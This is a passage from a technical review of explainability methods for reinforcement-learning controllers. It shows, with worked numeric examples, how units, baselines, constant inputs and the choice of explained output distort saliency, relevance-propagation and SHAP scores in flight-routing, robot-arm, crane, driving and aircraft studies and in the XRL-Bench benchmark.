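$$J_i(s) = \frac{\partial}{\partial s_i}\max_a Q(s,a)$$

Mehmeti and colleagues normalised these derivatives, plotted them as bar charts and divided a sample flight of 315 steps into three phases. Up to step 140, the zone's coordinates and the distance to the target had substantial scores. They interpreted this as the agent balancing safety and progress. Between steps 150 and 200, the aircraft passed close to the zone and the scores of the zone's coordinates peaked. They took this to mean that the agent was more aware of the zone and was starting to shift its attention to the target. From step 200, the distance dominated, the zone's scores fell and the $x$ coordinate gained importance, supposedly because the agent was lining up with the target.

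The scores support this interpretation much less than they appear to. It is easy to accept because it matches how a sensible pilot would fly the route.

### Predicted return is not the choice of turn

Like the value maps of the Atari agents, this derivative shows which inputs affect the predicted return. The agent's choice depends on how the actions compare, but the score leaves out the other two actions.

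Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Q-values are 120 for flying straight on and 118 for turning left, with turning right far behind. An extra mile of distance lowers both leading values by 4. An extra degree of heading raises the value of flying straight on by 0.3 and lowers that of turning left by 0.1. Ignoring signs, distance scores 4 and heading scores 0.3. Distance scores about thirteen times as high even though changing it moves both leading values equally and so doesn't affect the choice. If the heading falls by 5 degrees, both values become 118.5, and any further fall makes the agent turn left.

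The real agent may well behave like this. *Making Deep Q-learning methods robust to time discretization* (2019) proves, under smoothness assumptions, that the Q-values of all actions in a state approach the same number as time steps get shorter. A single 5-degree turn in a flight of 315 steps has little effect on the return, because the agent can reverse it at the next step. Most of the derivative is then common to all three actions. The account of the three phases also never discusses heading, the one input that the actions change directly.

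Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, make the same point for classifiers, where adding one function of the input to every output changes every derivative but no decision. Differentiating the difference between two Q-values removes the part they have in common:

$$D_i(s) = \frac{\partial}{\partial s_i}\big(Q(s,\text{straight}) - Q(s,\text{left})\big)$$

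In the example, this score is 0 for distance and 0.4 for heading.

### Miles, degrees and radians

Like the valve's derivatives, the scores of 4 and 0.3 also depend on the units. A radian is about 57.3 degrees and a nautical mile is 1.852 kilometres, so the same network behaviour gives these results:

| Units | Distance | Heading | Distance's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nautical miles, degrees | 4 | 0.3 | 93% |
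| Nautical miles, radians | 4 | 17.2 | 19% |
| Kilometres, radians | 2.16 | 17.2 | 11% |
| Metres, degrees | 0.00216 | 0.3 | 0.7% |

The aircraft would fly the same route in every row, as long as the network's first-layer weights changed to match the units. Normalising the derivatives afterwards doesn't help, because it only turns them into shares like those in the last column. Mehmeti and colleagues don't describe scaling the inputs.

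Multiplying each derivative by the range of its input makes the scores independent of the units. Distance falls by about 39 miles over a flight and the starting headings span 90 degrees, so the scores are 156 for distance and 27 for heading. Training the network on inputs normalised by those ranges has the same effect.

Five of the six inputs are in nautical miles, so in the three phases only heading's place in the ranking depends on the choice of units. But a shared unit isn't enough to make the other five inputs fairly comparable, because they vary by different amounts. The distance to the target routinely changes by a mile, while the zone's coordinates, as the study describes them, never change.

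### A zone that never moves

If the zone's centre is at (20, 20) in every training flight, each neuron in the first layer receives

$$z = (\text{terms from the other four inputs}) + 20w_5 + 20w_6 + b$$

where $w_5$ and $w_6$ are its weights on the zone's coordinates and $b$ is its bias, a constant that the network also learns. The last three terms always add up to a constant. Suppose that this constant is 10. The neuron could reach it with $w_5 = w_6 = 0$ and $b = 10$, with $w_5 = 0.5$ and nothing else, or with $w_5 = -1$, $w_6 = 0$ and $b = 30$. All three versions behave identically on every training flight, but their derivatives with respect to the zone's first coordinate are 0, 0.5 and −1. *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (2024) sets out the same equivalence between a bias and a weight on a constant input.

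Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, proved a much more general version. You can replace any classifier with one that gives the same outputs on all the data but has freely chosen derivatives in the directions in which the data never vary. Ordinary training doesn't produce arbitrary derivatives there. Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026), in *How to track your tangent space*, note for language models that regularisation and the network's capacity shape its behaviour away from the data. But the flights contain no information about what a different zone position would mean, so the derivatives can't reflect anything the agent learned about it.

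Because both coordinates equal 20, the usual training algorithms apply identical updates to $w_5$ and $w_6$. Any difference between the two coordinates' scores can therefore only come from the random initial weights.

The peak near the zone is consistent with this argument, because a constant input can produce one. The derivative of the largest Q-value with respect to that input is a sum over the first-layer neurons, where each term is the neuron's weight on the input times its effect on that Q-value. Those effects change as the aircraft moves, and the predicted return is likely to change steeply near a 200-point penalty. The score could therefore rise near the zone even if the coordinates acted only as an extra bias.

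An attribution whose baseline comes from the agent's own flights gives both coordinates exactly zero. Integrated gradients multiply by the difference between the current reading and the baseline reading, which is $20 - 20 = 0$. For Shapley values, revealing the coordinate replaces 20 with 20 and changes nothing. (A baseline of all zeros would not have this effect, and the next section covers how to choose one.)

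These two inputs never change, so they can't distinguish one situation from another, and zero is the right score for the information they carry. The aircraft still flies around the zone, so the network must have learned the zone's location, and that knowledge acts through the aircraft's own position. The derivative doesn't reflect this knowledge either. It correctly gives the change in predicted return if somebody enters a slightly wrong zone coordinate, but not whether the agent would avoid a zone that had really moved. An agent trained on a single zone has had no reason to learn to adjust its route when the zone moves. An experimenter could test whether it does by moving the zone in the simulator, updating the two inputs and watching the route.

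Moving the zone between training flights would give the agent that reason and let the data determine the two derivatives. But this would produce a new agent, whose scores would not explain the old one. For the existing agent, rescaled derivatives of the difference between two Q-values would be a clear improvement, but only for inputs that vary. Even then, the distance score needs careful interpretation because $x$ and $y$ determine the distance. On the line $x = 20$, the distance equals $y$, so the network could base the same prediction on either.

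### Relevance propagation and negative numbers

In *Explaining the Decisions of Deep Policy Networks for Robotic Manipulations*, Kim and Choi (2021) studied robot arms whose policies combine a camera image with numerical readings. The readings are joint positions and velocities and, in one task, also those of the end-effector (the gripper or tool at the end of the arm). The policies output motor torques, the turning forces at the joints. The three simulated tasks were reaching for a target, inserting a peg into a hole and opening a door. In the fourth task, a real Baxter robot reached with one hand for the other.

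Their main tool was relevance propagation, which Beylier and colleagues also used to divide an Atari agent's output among its inputs layer by layer. Kim and Choi used a version called the $z^+$ rule, from Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*. If neuron $j$ has relevance $R_j$, then neuron $i$ in the layer below receives

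$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}^+}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'} w_{i'j}^+}\,R_j$$

where $x_i$ is its activation and $w_{ij}^+$ is the weight between the two neurons if that weight is positive, and 0 otherwise. Suppose that a neuron with relevance 6 receives contributions of 2, 1 and −1. The rule ignores the −1 and divides the 6 in the ratio 2 to 1, so the three neurons below get 4, 2 and 0.

Montavon and colleagues derived the $z^+$ rule for inputs that are never negative, such as the activations that follow a ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with 0. A motor torque can be negative, though, because a joint turns both ways. Suppose two hidden neurons with activations 2 and 1 feed a motor through weights of −1.5 and 1. The torque is $-3 + 1 = -2$. The $z^+$ rule uses only the positive weight, so it assigns the whole −2 to the second neuron, even though that neuron increased the torque by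 1. Relevance from different motors can also cancel, so a neuron that receives 2 from one motor and −2 from another appears irrelevant to both.

Kim and Choi therefore flip the signs of the weights that lead to a negative output and distribute the absolute value of the torque. In the example, the first neuron now gets 2 and the second gets 0.

Negative readings need a similar correction. A joint position of −0.5 with a weight of −2 contributes $+1$ to a neuron, but the original rule gives it nothing because the weight is negative. Kim and Choi flip the signs of both the reading and its weight, which leaves their product unchanged. The rule for the input layer then becomes

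$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{\max(0,\,x_i w_{ij})}{\sum_{i'} \max(0,\,x_{i'} w_{i'j})}\,R_j$$

(The published formula omits the factor $R_j$, which is needed to pass relevance down.) If a joint velocity also contributes 1 to that neuron, the position and the velocity now share the neuron's relevance equally. Negative contributions still receive no relevance, however large they are.

Montavon and colleagues already had a rule for inputs that can be positive or negative, which divides relevance in proportion to the squared weights. But the rule doesn't use the current readings, and its shares depend on the units. Kim and Choi's version avoids the unit problem because converting a reading from degrees to radians makes the number 57.3 times smaller and its weight 57.3 times larger, so their product stays the same.

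### From torque to movement

The policy has one output per joint, so Kim and Choi needed a way to combine their scores. Equal torques at the shoulder and the wrist don't move the end-effector equally far. They weight joint $j$ by

$$\alpha_j \propto \frac{\Delta p_{t,j}}{\tau_j}$$

where $\tau_j$ is its torque and $\Delta p_{t,j}$ is how far the end-effector moves at time $t$ when only that torque acts, calculated from the arm's mechanics. If one unit of torque moves the end-effector 4 cm at the shoulder and 1 cm at the wrist, the shoulder's scores count four times as much. This is a sensible choice of what to explain, but it measures distance and ignores direction. Two joints that push the end-effector in opposite directions both add to the total.

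### What the arm's scores showed

The camera image received about 20% of the relevance in simulated reaching, 60% in peg insertion, 30% in door opening and 35% on the Baxter robot. The rest went to the numerical readings, mostly to positions and little to velocities. In all four tasks, the image's share was high at the first step and then fell, while the position readings' share rose.

The early peak for the image makes sense, because each policy had to cope with several starting arrangements and, according to Kim and Choi, the joint positions initially give no clue to where the target is. When they moved the target partway through a run, the share of the joint positions dropped suddenly and the shares of the image and the velocities rose. The positions' share recovered a few steps later. This is the best evidence in the study, because only the camera could detect the change and the scores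 responded as expected.

The heat maps over the image are harder to interpret. They marked some regions as relevant that seemed unrelated to the task, and in door opening these regions scored higher than the rest, yet the robot still succeeded. Kim and Choi conclude that a policy need not rely on task-relevant parts of the image. The maps could also be wrong. Covering those regions would have helped decide between the two explanations.

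To check their scores, Kim and Choi compared the altered $z^+$ rule with a related propagation method and with guided backpropagation (which passes back only positive derivatives) multiplied by the inputs. The trends agreed, but this is weaker confirmation than it appears. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) found that, on image classifiers, maps from both the $z^+$ rule and guided backpropagation barely depend on the network's later layers. The $z^+$ rule multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries at each layer, so after many layers the relevance points in almost the same direction whatever the output. Kim and Choi's sign changes keep the entries non-negative, but the effect may be milder for the numerical readings because they pass through only a few layers.

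Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) dispute how much such findings count against a method in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They showed that uninformative random maps easily pass tests that randomise a network's weights. When they blurred parts of the image instead, relevance propagation and guided backpropagation did better than several gradient methods. Kim and Choi ran neither kind of test on the arm. They defended the $z^+$ rule by its solid theoretical background, but Sixt and Landgraf (2022) have since shown in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* that the underlying theory either reduces to the derivative times the input or is loose enough to justify any explanation.

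All three methods also multiply by the reading, so their results depend on where its scale puts zero. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues, 2017) demonstrated this with two digit classifiers. One used pixel values from 0 to 1, and the other used the same values shifted to run from −1 to 0, with a bias adjusted to make the outputs identical. The derivatives also matched, but relevance propagation gave different maps. The zero of a robot arm's joint angle is a convention, so measuring the angle from another position could change its share of the attribution.

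Velocity has a natural zero, but its relevance shrinks as the reading approaches zero, even if the policy responds to velocity in the same way. Kim and Choi conclude that velocity readings guide the large movements early on and position readings guide the fine movements near the target, but the relevance of velocity would also fall if the arm merely slowed down as it approached. To check whether the policy's response really weakens, one could add the same small amount to a velocity reading early and late in a run and compare the changes in torque.

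## A crane controller: Shapley values and the choice of baseline

The robot arm's relevance scores depended on where each sensor's scale puts zero, which nobody had deliberately chosen as a reference point. Shapley values require the analyst to choose a reference point, called the baseline. When Wang and colleagues at Hitachi applied SHAP to their crane controller, three baselines gave three different accounts of which inputs the same agent relied on.

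### The crane and the method

A trolley runs along a horizontal rail with a load hanging from it on a wire. The controller has to bring the load to a goal position as fast as possible, with almost no swing on arrival. Its four inputs are the distance travelled, the trolley's speed, the angle of the wire and the angular velocity of the swing. Its two actions are to accelerate the trolley at a constant rate, up to a speed of 0.73 metres per second, and to slow it at the same rate until it stops.

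The agent is a DQN, so its network outputs one Q-value for each action. After training, Wang and colleagues added an argmax operator, which returns the action with the higher Q-value. They recorded a run and used domain knowledge to pick a baseline from it. They then computed the four inputs' scores at every time step with KernelSHAP, and interpreted a high score as the agent paying attention to that input.

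The argmax avoids the main problem with the flight-routing agent's scores, because an input no longer gets credit for moving both Q-values equally. But the chosen action changes only in jumps, so Jacobian saliency and integrated gradients would score all four inputs zero at almost every time step. KernelSHAP still works because it replaces whole readings with their baseline values and checks whether the action changes.

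The argmax also hides how close the decision was, since Q-values of 5.1 and 5 produce the same output as 9 and 5. If the action never varies, there is no change in output to divide among the inputs. *ReShap* (2026) describes a Ms. Pac-Man agent that took the same action throughout the recorded run and whose inputs received negligible SHAP scores. Such scores don't mean that the network ignores its inputs. With two actions, an analyst could instead explain the difference between the Q-values, whose sign gives the decision and whose size gives the margin. Gradient-based methods can also use the slopes of this difference.

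### Three baselines, three accounts

Wang and colleagues reported these leading inputs for the same agent:

| Baseline | Early in the run | On the way | Near the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start position | Speed | Wire angle, while travelling fast | Distance |
| Middle position | Distance, until about 5 seconds | Other inputs, around 8 seconds | Distance |
| Goal position | Distance | Distance and speed | Speed |

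With the goal as baseline, the scores of distance and speed were similar in size but had opposite signs.

Wang and colleagues draw their main conclusions from the first row. They write that a human operator first watches distance and speed to stop near the goal quickly, then steadies the swinging load with small movements timed to the wire's angle. The agent is faster because it corrects the swing while still travelling at high speed, using short bursts of acceleration and braking. They take the wire angle's high score during this high-speed travel as a sign of this strategy.

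### One constant weight, three curves

Much of this pattern would appear even if the agent used its inputs in exactly the same way from start to finish. Suppose that the output is a weighted sum in which position $x$ has a constant weight $w$. Changing the position from its baseline value $x'$ to its current value then changes the output by $w(x-x')$, whichever other inputs already have their current values. The average over all orders is the same amount, so the Shapley value is

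$$\phi_x = w(x - x')$$

Lundberg and Lee give this formula for linear models, with the average reading as the baseline. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues derive it step by step in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020).

Suppose the trip is 10 metres long. The position score goes from 0 to $10w$ with the start as baseline, from $-10w$ to 0 with the goal, and from $-5w$ to $5w$ with the middle. All three are the same line with slope $w$, shifted up or down. If the size of the score measures attention, the agent attends to position late in the trip, early, or at both ends, depending only on the baseline. This matches everything in the table about when distance was important.

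The speed scores need a second assumption. Let the rule add 1 point towards braking for every metre travelled, and up to 2 points for speed, in proportion, with the full 2 at maximum speed. The trolley is at rest at the start and at the goal, and moves at full speed in the middle. The scores for position and speed are then:

| State | Start as baseline | Middle as baseline | Goal as baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
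| 1 m, full speed | 1 and 2 | −4 and 0 | −9 and 2 |
| 5 m, full speed | 5 and 2 | 0 and 0 | −5 and 2 |
| 9.5 m, half speed | 9.5 and 1 | 4.5 and −1 | −0.5 and 1 |

With the start as baseline, speed has the largest score early and position has the largest score late. With the goal as baseline, position has the largest score early and speed has the largest late, and the two scores have opposite signs. With the middle as baseline, position has the largest score at both ends, and both inputs score zero halfway, so the swing can have the largest score there. So even though this rule's weights never change, it reproduces most of what Wang and colleagues reported.

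The wire angle is harder to explain this way. The wire hangs almost straight at both the start and the goal, so a constant weight would give the angle nearly the same scores under either baseline. Halfway along, the position scores are also the same size under both (5 and −5), so the ranking by size should be the same there. But in the published accounts, the angle is prominent in fast travel with one baseline, while distance and speed are the main inputs with the other. Either the angle ranked highest at some other point of the trip, or the network isn't close to linear.

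### When the output is the action itself

The chosen action can't be a weighted sum, because it jumps between two values. Suppose the same rule brakes whenever the total exceeds 9 points, and we explain the action (0 for accelerating, 1 for braking) instead of the total.

At 8 metres and full speed, the total is 10 and the trolley brakes. With the start as baseline, neither reading reaches the threshold alone, so each gets 0.5. The goal baseline is 10 metres at rest, where the rule also brakes. If position changes first, the total drops to 8 and the action switches to accelerating, a change of −1. Changing speed then brings the total back to 10 and the action back to braking, a change of +1. If speed changes first, the total rises to 12 and then returns to 10, so the trolley brakes throughout. Averaged over the two orders, position gets −0.5 and speed gets 0.5.

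These scores are opposite partly because of a constraint on Shapley values. Whenever the agent takes the same action as in a single baseline state, the scores must add up to zero, so if two inputs dominate, their scores must nearly cancel. This could explain why Wang and colleagues saw scores of similar size and opposite sign with the goal as baseline, at least when the agent was braking.

The early speed scores are now hard to explain. The agent has to accelerate to leave the start, so while it keeps accelerating, the four scores computed with the start baseline must sum to zero. In the two-input example, every score is zero until the trolley brakes. A large speed score early in the run can arise only if the network brakes for some mixture of starting and current readings, possibly one that never occurs on a real crane. The published order doesn't show which mixture produced the score, or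 whether the agent's use of speed changed at all during the trip.

The crane's policy may not be a simple weighted rule, but the baseline alone can shift the scores from speed to distance, so such a shift isn't evidence that the agent has changed how it uses these inputs. Researchers still plot scores over time to look for such changes. *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025) follows SHAP scores along the control schedule of an industrial compressed-air system to show how the relevance of each input changes. There too, a rising curve could mean only that a reading is moving away from its baseline value.

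### Choosing the baseline by its explanation

Wang and colleagues chose the start position as the baseline. Expert operators accelerate the crane, hold it at maximum speed, and then slow it down, and the scores from this baseline made sense for these three phases. More generally, they recommend using domain knowledge and human intuition to select both the baseline and the resulting explanation.

There is a good argument for using domain knowledge to choose the baseline. Merrick and Taly (2019) argue in *The Explanation Game* that every baseline sets up a contrast, so analysts should deliberately choose one that matches the contrast they care about. Kumar and colleagues phrase the resulting question as "Why f(x) rather than f(r)?", where r is the baseline.

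In one of Merrick and Taly's examples, a model rejected a loan application. The applicant's credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio all had attributions of 0.00 when the application was compared with all applications. The attributions were 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03 when it was compared only with accepted ones. The second comparison is more useful for finding out what separated this applicant from the successful ones.

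On this view, the crane's curves don't contradict each other. The curves for the start baseline explain why the agent is braking now when it accelerated at the start, while those for the goal baseline explain why it is still accelerating when it would brake at the goal. Sarpong and Commey say the question of which of two such explanations is correct is usually ill-posed.

There is also no safe default baseline. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) notes that tables of numbers rarely have a neutral reference point, and that zero, the mean and the median can give fundamentally different attributions. Averaging over many baselines can also hide an important input. Merrick and Taly explained a prediction of 210 bicycle rentals in a particular hour. The hour of the day had the largest attribution of any input in over 60% of the individual comparisons, but its positive and negative values cancelled,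 leaving an average of only 3 rentals. Similarly, when the crane is halfway, the start and goal baselines give position scores of $5w$ and $-5w$, which average to 0.

An analyst can use domain knowledge to choose the question. But if the analyst looks at several answers and keeps the one that experts like, the experts' agreement isn't evidence that the agent works as they expect, because the analyst selected for it. Intuition also doesn't single out the start position as the baseline in this case. The goal baseline makes distance and speed the main inputs, and a human operator is supposed to watch those first.

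Kumar and colleagues warn that people who judge importance scores by intuition are prone to confirmation bias. They cite fieldwork at a company where managers immediately decided a model was useful because some of its highly weighted inputs matched their business intuitions.

Good performance doesn't validate an explanation either. In *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) trained a network to forecast Lorenz-63, a chaotic system with three variables, and used its known equations to work out what the attribution scores should be if the network had learned the physics. The network was extremely accurate ($R^2 = 0.9999$), but its scores could be furthest from these reference values where its forecasts were best.

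It would be better to choose the question before computing any scores, show results for other baselines too, and test the important claims on the crane. For the claim about swing, an experimenter could hold the wire-angle reading at zero during the fast part of the trip and measure how much the load swings on arrival. If the agent uses the angle then to steady the load, the swing should increase.

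### Baselines for a car, a highway and an aircraft

Later studies of numerical controllers chose their baselines differently. Liessner, Dohmen and Wiering (2021), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Longitudinal Control*, studied a simulated car that must save energy and obey speed limits. Its seven inputs are its speed, its previous acceleration, the current speed limit, the next two limits and the distances to them. The action is a continuous value from −1 (maximum braking) to 1 (maximum acceleration), so the argmax problem doesn't arise.

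Liessner and colleagues used the states of the test drive itself as background data, which gave an average output of 0.08. At 270 metres, the car was travelling at 21.7 m/s under a speed limit of 33.3 m/s and accelerating fully. The current speed limit contributed 1.45, the speed −0.78, the previous acceleration 0.09, and the other four inputs together 0.16. They concluded that the car was accelerating fully mainly because of the high limit.

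This reasonably explains why the car accelerated harder here than on average during this drive, but it depends on the route. If the limit had been 33.3 m/s everywhere, replacing the current limit with one from the background data would have changed nothing, so the limit would have scored 0 in the same state.

Their reading of the speed scores has a similar weakness. Low speeds pushed the action up and high speeds pushed it down, and they inferred that the agent tries to keep a particular average speed. A constant negative weight on speed would also produce this pattern, with the scores changing sign at the average speed of the test drive. On a faster route, the same policy's scores would change sign at a higher speed.

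In 2022, researchers used integrated gradients instead of SHAP to explain two highway-driving agents, one that chose manoeuvres and one that controlled acceleration. Their baseline was an empty three-lane highway, with the car at the maximum legal speed and not accelerating. This baseline is easy to understand, and the attributions show how the current traffic and the car's own motion change the agent's output compared with undisturbed driving.

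The researchers then correlated the scores with the readings. For the decision to stay in lane, the score of the car's speed fell as the speed rose, and they interpreted this as the agent paying less attention to speed, much as human drivers do. But the score can change with speed even if the agent's attention doesn't. With a constant weight $w$, the score is $w(v-v')$, which correlates perfectly with the speed $v$, positively or negatively depending on the sign of $w$. Its size also shrinks to zero as the car approaches the baseline speed $v'$.

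The study's most useful findings were two programming errors. A plot of scores against readings showed that the software had scaled the car's lateral position to the range −2 to 0 instead of −1 to 1. Scores of zero in every sample revealed a faulty connection that kept part of the input from reaching the agent.

de Haro Pizarroso and van Kampen (2023), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for the Analysis of Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to make the baseline matter much less. At Delft University of Technology, they trained a controller that keeps learning during flight and tested it on a simulated Cessna Citation, close to a stall and at a large sideslip angle (with the nose pointing well away from the direction of travel). They split each flight into time segments, drew 200 random background states per segment, and plotted each input's SHAP score against its reading.

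Most of the plots were nearly straight lines, and the researchers used only the slopes. This helps because, for a constant weight, $w(x-x') = wx - wx'$, so the baseline $x'$ changes the line's height but not its slope. Their network also has no bias terms, so when all its inputs are zero it adds nothing to the control surfaces' resting positions, and the constant parts must cancel out.

They then built a linear controller from the slopes and compared its commands with the recorded ones. Unlike a comparison with expert intuition, this check could fail, and at first it partly did. The linear controller matched the aileron and rudder commands closely but did much worse on the elevator, and in one manoeuvre it missed a whole frequency component of the movement. De Haro Pizarroso and van Kampen attributed this to the network's weights, which had kept changing slightly within each segment. Dividing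 the time into 6 or 10 shorter pieces, each with its own slopes, brought the linear controller's commands closer to the recorded ones.

One of their conclusions still depends on the baseline. The commanded sideslip angle was 13 degrees throughout and its score was always 0, so they suggested that the controller was holding the angle without relying on the command. But every background state also contained 13 degrees, so the score had to be 0 whatever the network did with that input. The same is true of the coordinates of the no-fly zone. Changing the command in the simulator and watching whether the aircraft follows would show whether the controller uses it.

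## Game and control benchmarks: seven methods compared on numerical inputs

De Haro Pizarroso and van Kampen's plots were nearly straight lines, so they could test their explanation by building a controller from it. *XRL-Bench* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2024) introduces tests that work for any set of importance scores. The tests alter the inputs that a method ranks as important, then the ones it ranks as unimportant, and compare the effects on the agent's decision. Xiong, Hu and colleagues applied them to seven methods on four games with numerical inputs.

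In Cart Pole, the simplest game, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a hinged pole upright. The four inputs are the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. Lunar Lander has eight inputs: two coordinates, two velocities, the craft's angle and angular velocity, and a signal for each of its two legs that is 1 when the leg touches the ground and 0 otherwise. The agent fires one of three engines or none. Flappy Bird has 12 inputs and two actions. Dunk City Dynasty is a commercial basketball game from NetEase, where Xiong and colleagues work. It has 520 inputs and 52 actions. DQNs play the first three games, and an actor-critic agent plays the basketball game.

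Three of the seven methods are integrated gradients, SARFA and Greydanus and colleagues' blur, listed in the benchmark as perturbation saliency. DeepSHAP approximates Shapley values by passing differences from a baseline backwards through the network, and GradientSHAP combines SHAP with integrated gradients. TabularLIME fits a linear model to the policy's outputs around the current state and uses the coefficients as scores. Xiong and colleagues' own method, TabularSHAP, trains a set of decision trees to imitate the agent and computes Shapley values for the trees.

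### Four measures of fidelity and one of stability

The four fidelity measures differ in which inputs they alter, and how:

| Measure | Inputs altered | Alteration | What it records | Better if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM | The $k$ most important | Set to zero | Share of states where the action stays the same | Low |
| AUM | The $k$ least important | Set to zero | Share of states where the action stays the same | High |
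| PGI | The $k$ most important | Add a little random noise | Average change in the output | High |
| PGU | The $k$ least important | Add a little random noise | Average change in the output | Low |

Xiong and colleagues compute each measure for every $k$ from one to the total number of inputs, and report the area under the resulting curve. AIM and AUM are closely related to the comprehensiveness and sufficiency measures that Sarpong and Commey list.

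To see how AIM works, suppose that a Cart Pole agent pushes right whenever

$$x + \dot{x} + 4\theta + 2\dot\theta > 0$$

and left otherwise, where $x$ and $\dot x$ are the cart's position and velocity and $\theta$ and $\dot\theta$ are the pole's angle and angular velocity. In the state $(0.2, -0.3, 0.1, -0.05)$, the four terms are 0.2, −0.3, 0.4 and −0.1. They add up to 0.2, so the agent pushes right. With zero as the baseline, these terms are also the inputs' Shapley values. Masking the inputs in order of the size of their scores gives:

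| Inputs set to zero | Remaining total | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Angle | −0.2 | Left |
| Angle, cart velocity | 0.1 | Right |
| Angle, cart velocity, position | −0.1 | Left |
| All four | 0 | Left |

The action matches the original in one row out of four, so AIM for this state is about 0.25. Masking in reverse order, starting with the angular velocity, leaves the action unchanged until the last step, so AUM is about 0.75.

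The last row doesn't depend on the scores. Once every input is zero, all states look the same to the agent, so it always picks the same action. In Flappy Bird, the agent flaps about once for every ten times it does nothing. If it also does nothing when all its inputs are zero, AIM ends at about 0.91 for every method.

The fifth measure, relative input stability (RIS), records how much the scores change when the state changes slightly. If $e_x$ is the list of scores at state $x$, then

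$$\mathrm{RIS}(x) = \max_{x'} \frac{\left\lVert (e_x - e_{x'})/e_x \right\rVert}{\max\left(\left\lVert (x - x')/x \right\rVert,\; \epsilon\right)}$$

where $x'$ ranges over nearby states and the small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. Lower values mean more stable scores.

### The ranking depends on the measure

These are the results for Lunar Lander:

| Method | RIS (low) | AIM (low) | AUM (high) | PGI (high) | PGU (low) |
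|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularSHAP | 2.646 | 0.116 | 0.693 | 5.258 | 4.895 |
| DeepSHAP | 2.623 | 0.188 | 0.663 | 5.988 | 4.321 |
| GradientSHAP | 3.134 | 0.203 | 0.614 | 5.963 | 4.317 |
| Integrated gradients | 2.800 | 0.203 | 0.618 | 5.930 | 4.375 |
| TabularLIME | 2.871 | 0.323 | 0.472 | 6.179 | 3.755 |
| Perturbation saliency | 4.878 | 0.382 | 0.353 | 4.847 | 5.528 |
| SARFA | 6.408 | 0.388 | 0.363 | 4.953 | 5.169 |

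TabularSHAP is best on both masking measures but fifth on both noise measures, where TabularLIME is first. DeepSHAP is the most stable by a tiny margin. In the basketball game, SARFA and perturbation saliency are second and third on PGI but last on AIM. Small differences between methods are weak evidence, because the comparison uses one agent per game and the published tables include no measure of spread.

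Rankings also change between games when agents take images as input. Zuo, Khan and colleagues compared six methods on such agents in *Why the Agent Made that Decision*. On Super Mario Bros, LIME scored 78.7% on their accuracy measure, while SARFA and the blur method both scored 16.9%. On a driving simulator, SARFA scored 97.6%, the blur method 92.7% and LIME 77.8%.

The last two methods in the Lunar Lander table, SARFA and perturbation saliency, have a more serious problem. Masking the inputs SARFA rated most important preserved the action slightly more often than masking those it rated least important (0.388 against 0.363). Adding noise to the inputs it rated unimportant also changed the output more than adding noise to those it rated important. Perturbation saliency failed in the same two ways.

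In a random ranking, the top and bottom inputs would be equally influential on average, so AIM would roughly equal AUM, and PGI would roughly equal PGU. By this standard, SARFA and perturbation saliency did no better than chance here. The German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) includes random rankings among the standard comparisons in its catalogue of explanation measures. Xiong and colleagues' tables don't include a random ranking, which makes these failures easy to overlook.

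On Flappy Bird, AIM exceeded AUM for every method except TabularSHAP. (The accompanying text states the reverse, that AUM exceeded AIM, but its conclusion that the six methods failed matches the table.) Cart Pole has the most revealing results:

| Method | AIM (low) | AUM (high) | PGI (high) | PGU (low) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularSHAP | 0.134 | 0.960 | 0.452 | 0.522 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.260 | 0.837 | 0.654 | 0.311 |
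| Perturbation saliency | 0.556 | 0.574 | 0.411 | 0.569 |
| SARFA | 0.602 | 0.558 | 0.503 | 0.569 |
| TabularLIME | 0.613 | 0.564 | 0.646 | 0.329 |

TabularSHAP has the best masking results of all seven methods, but fails the noise test. TabularLIME does the opposite.

### Why masking and noise disagree

Xiong and colleagues attribute TabularSHAP's average results on PGI and PGU to the uncertainty that perturbations introduce. The two kinds of test measure different things, which is a more specific reason to expect their results to conflict.

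In the Cart Pole rule above, noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 changes the total by an average of 0.008 times the input's weight, whatever the current readings are. The average change is 0.032 for the angle, 0.016 for the angular velocity and 0.008 for each of the other two inputs. Adding small noise therefore measures the derivative, whereas setting an input to zero removes its whole term, the weight times the reading.

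When the pole is almost upright, the readings might be 0.3, 0.2, 0.01 and 0.01, which give terms of 0.3, 0.2, 0.04 and 0.02. A correct attribution ranks position first and angular velocity last, but noise in the angular velocity changes the total twice as much as the same noise in the position. These scores would fail the noise test even though they describe the rule exactly. Such states should be common, because a competent agent keeps the pole nearly upright.

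This fits TabularLIME's results, because the coefficients of a linear model fitted near the current state resemble derivatives. But it can't be the whole explanation, because integrated gradients also measure contributions from a baseline and did well on both tests.

The results probably also depend on which output each method explains and each test measures. The noise tests, PGI and PGU, measure changes in the network's output for the chosen action, which in these DQNs is a Q-value. As with the flight-routing agent, an input can change a Q-value without affecting the choice between actions. The masking tests, AIM and AUM, count only changes of action. TabularSHAP's trees learn only which action the agent takes, so the method has an advantage on the masking tests and a disadvantage on the noise tests.

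Adding noise also raises the problem of units again. Xiong and colleagues describe it only as a small amount of Gaussian noise. If every input received the same amount, noise of 0.01 would be a centimetre for cart position but more than half a degree for pole angle.

### Zero is a reading

Xiong and colleagues call zero a reference padding value, but in Cart Pole, setting all four inputs to zero describes a motionless cart in the centre of the track with a perfectly upright pole. Masking every input therefore gives the agent a state that appears to need no correction.

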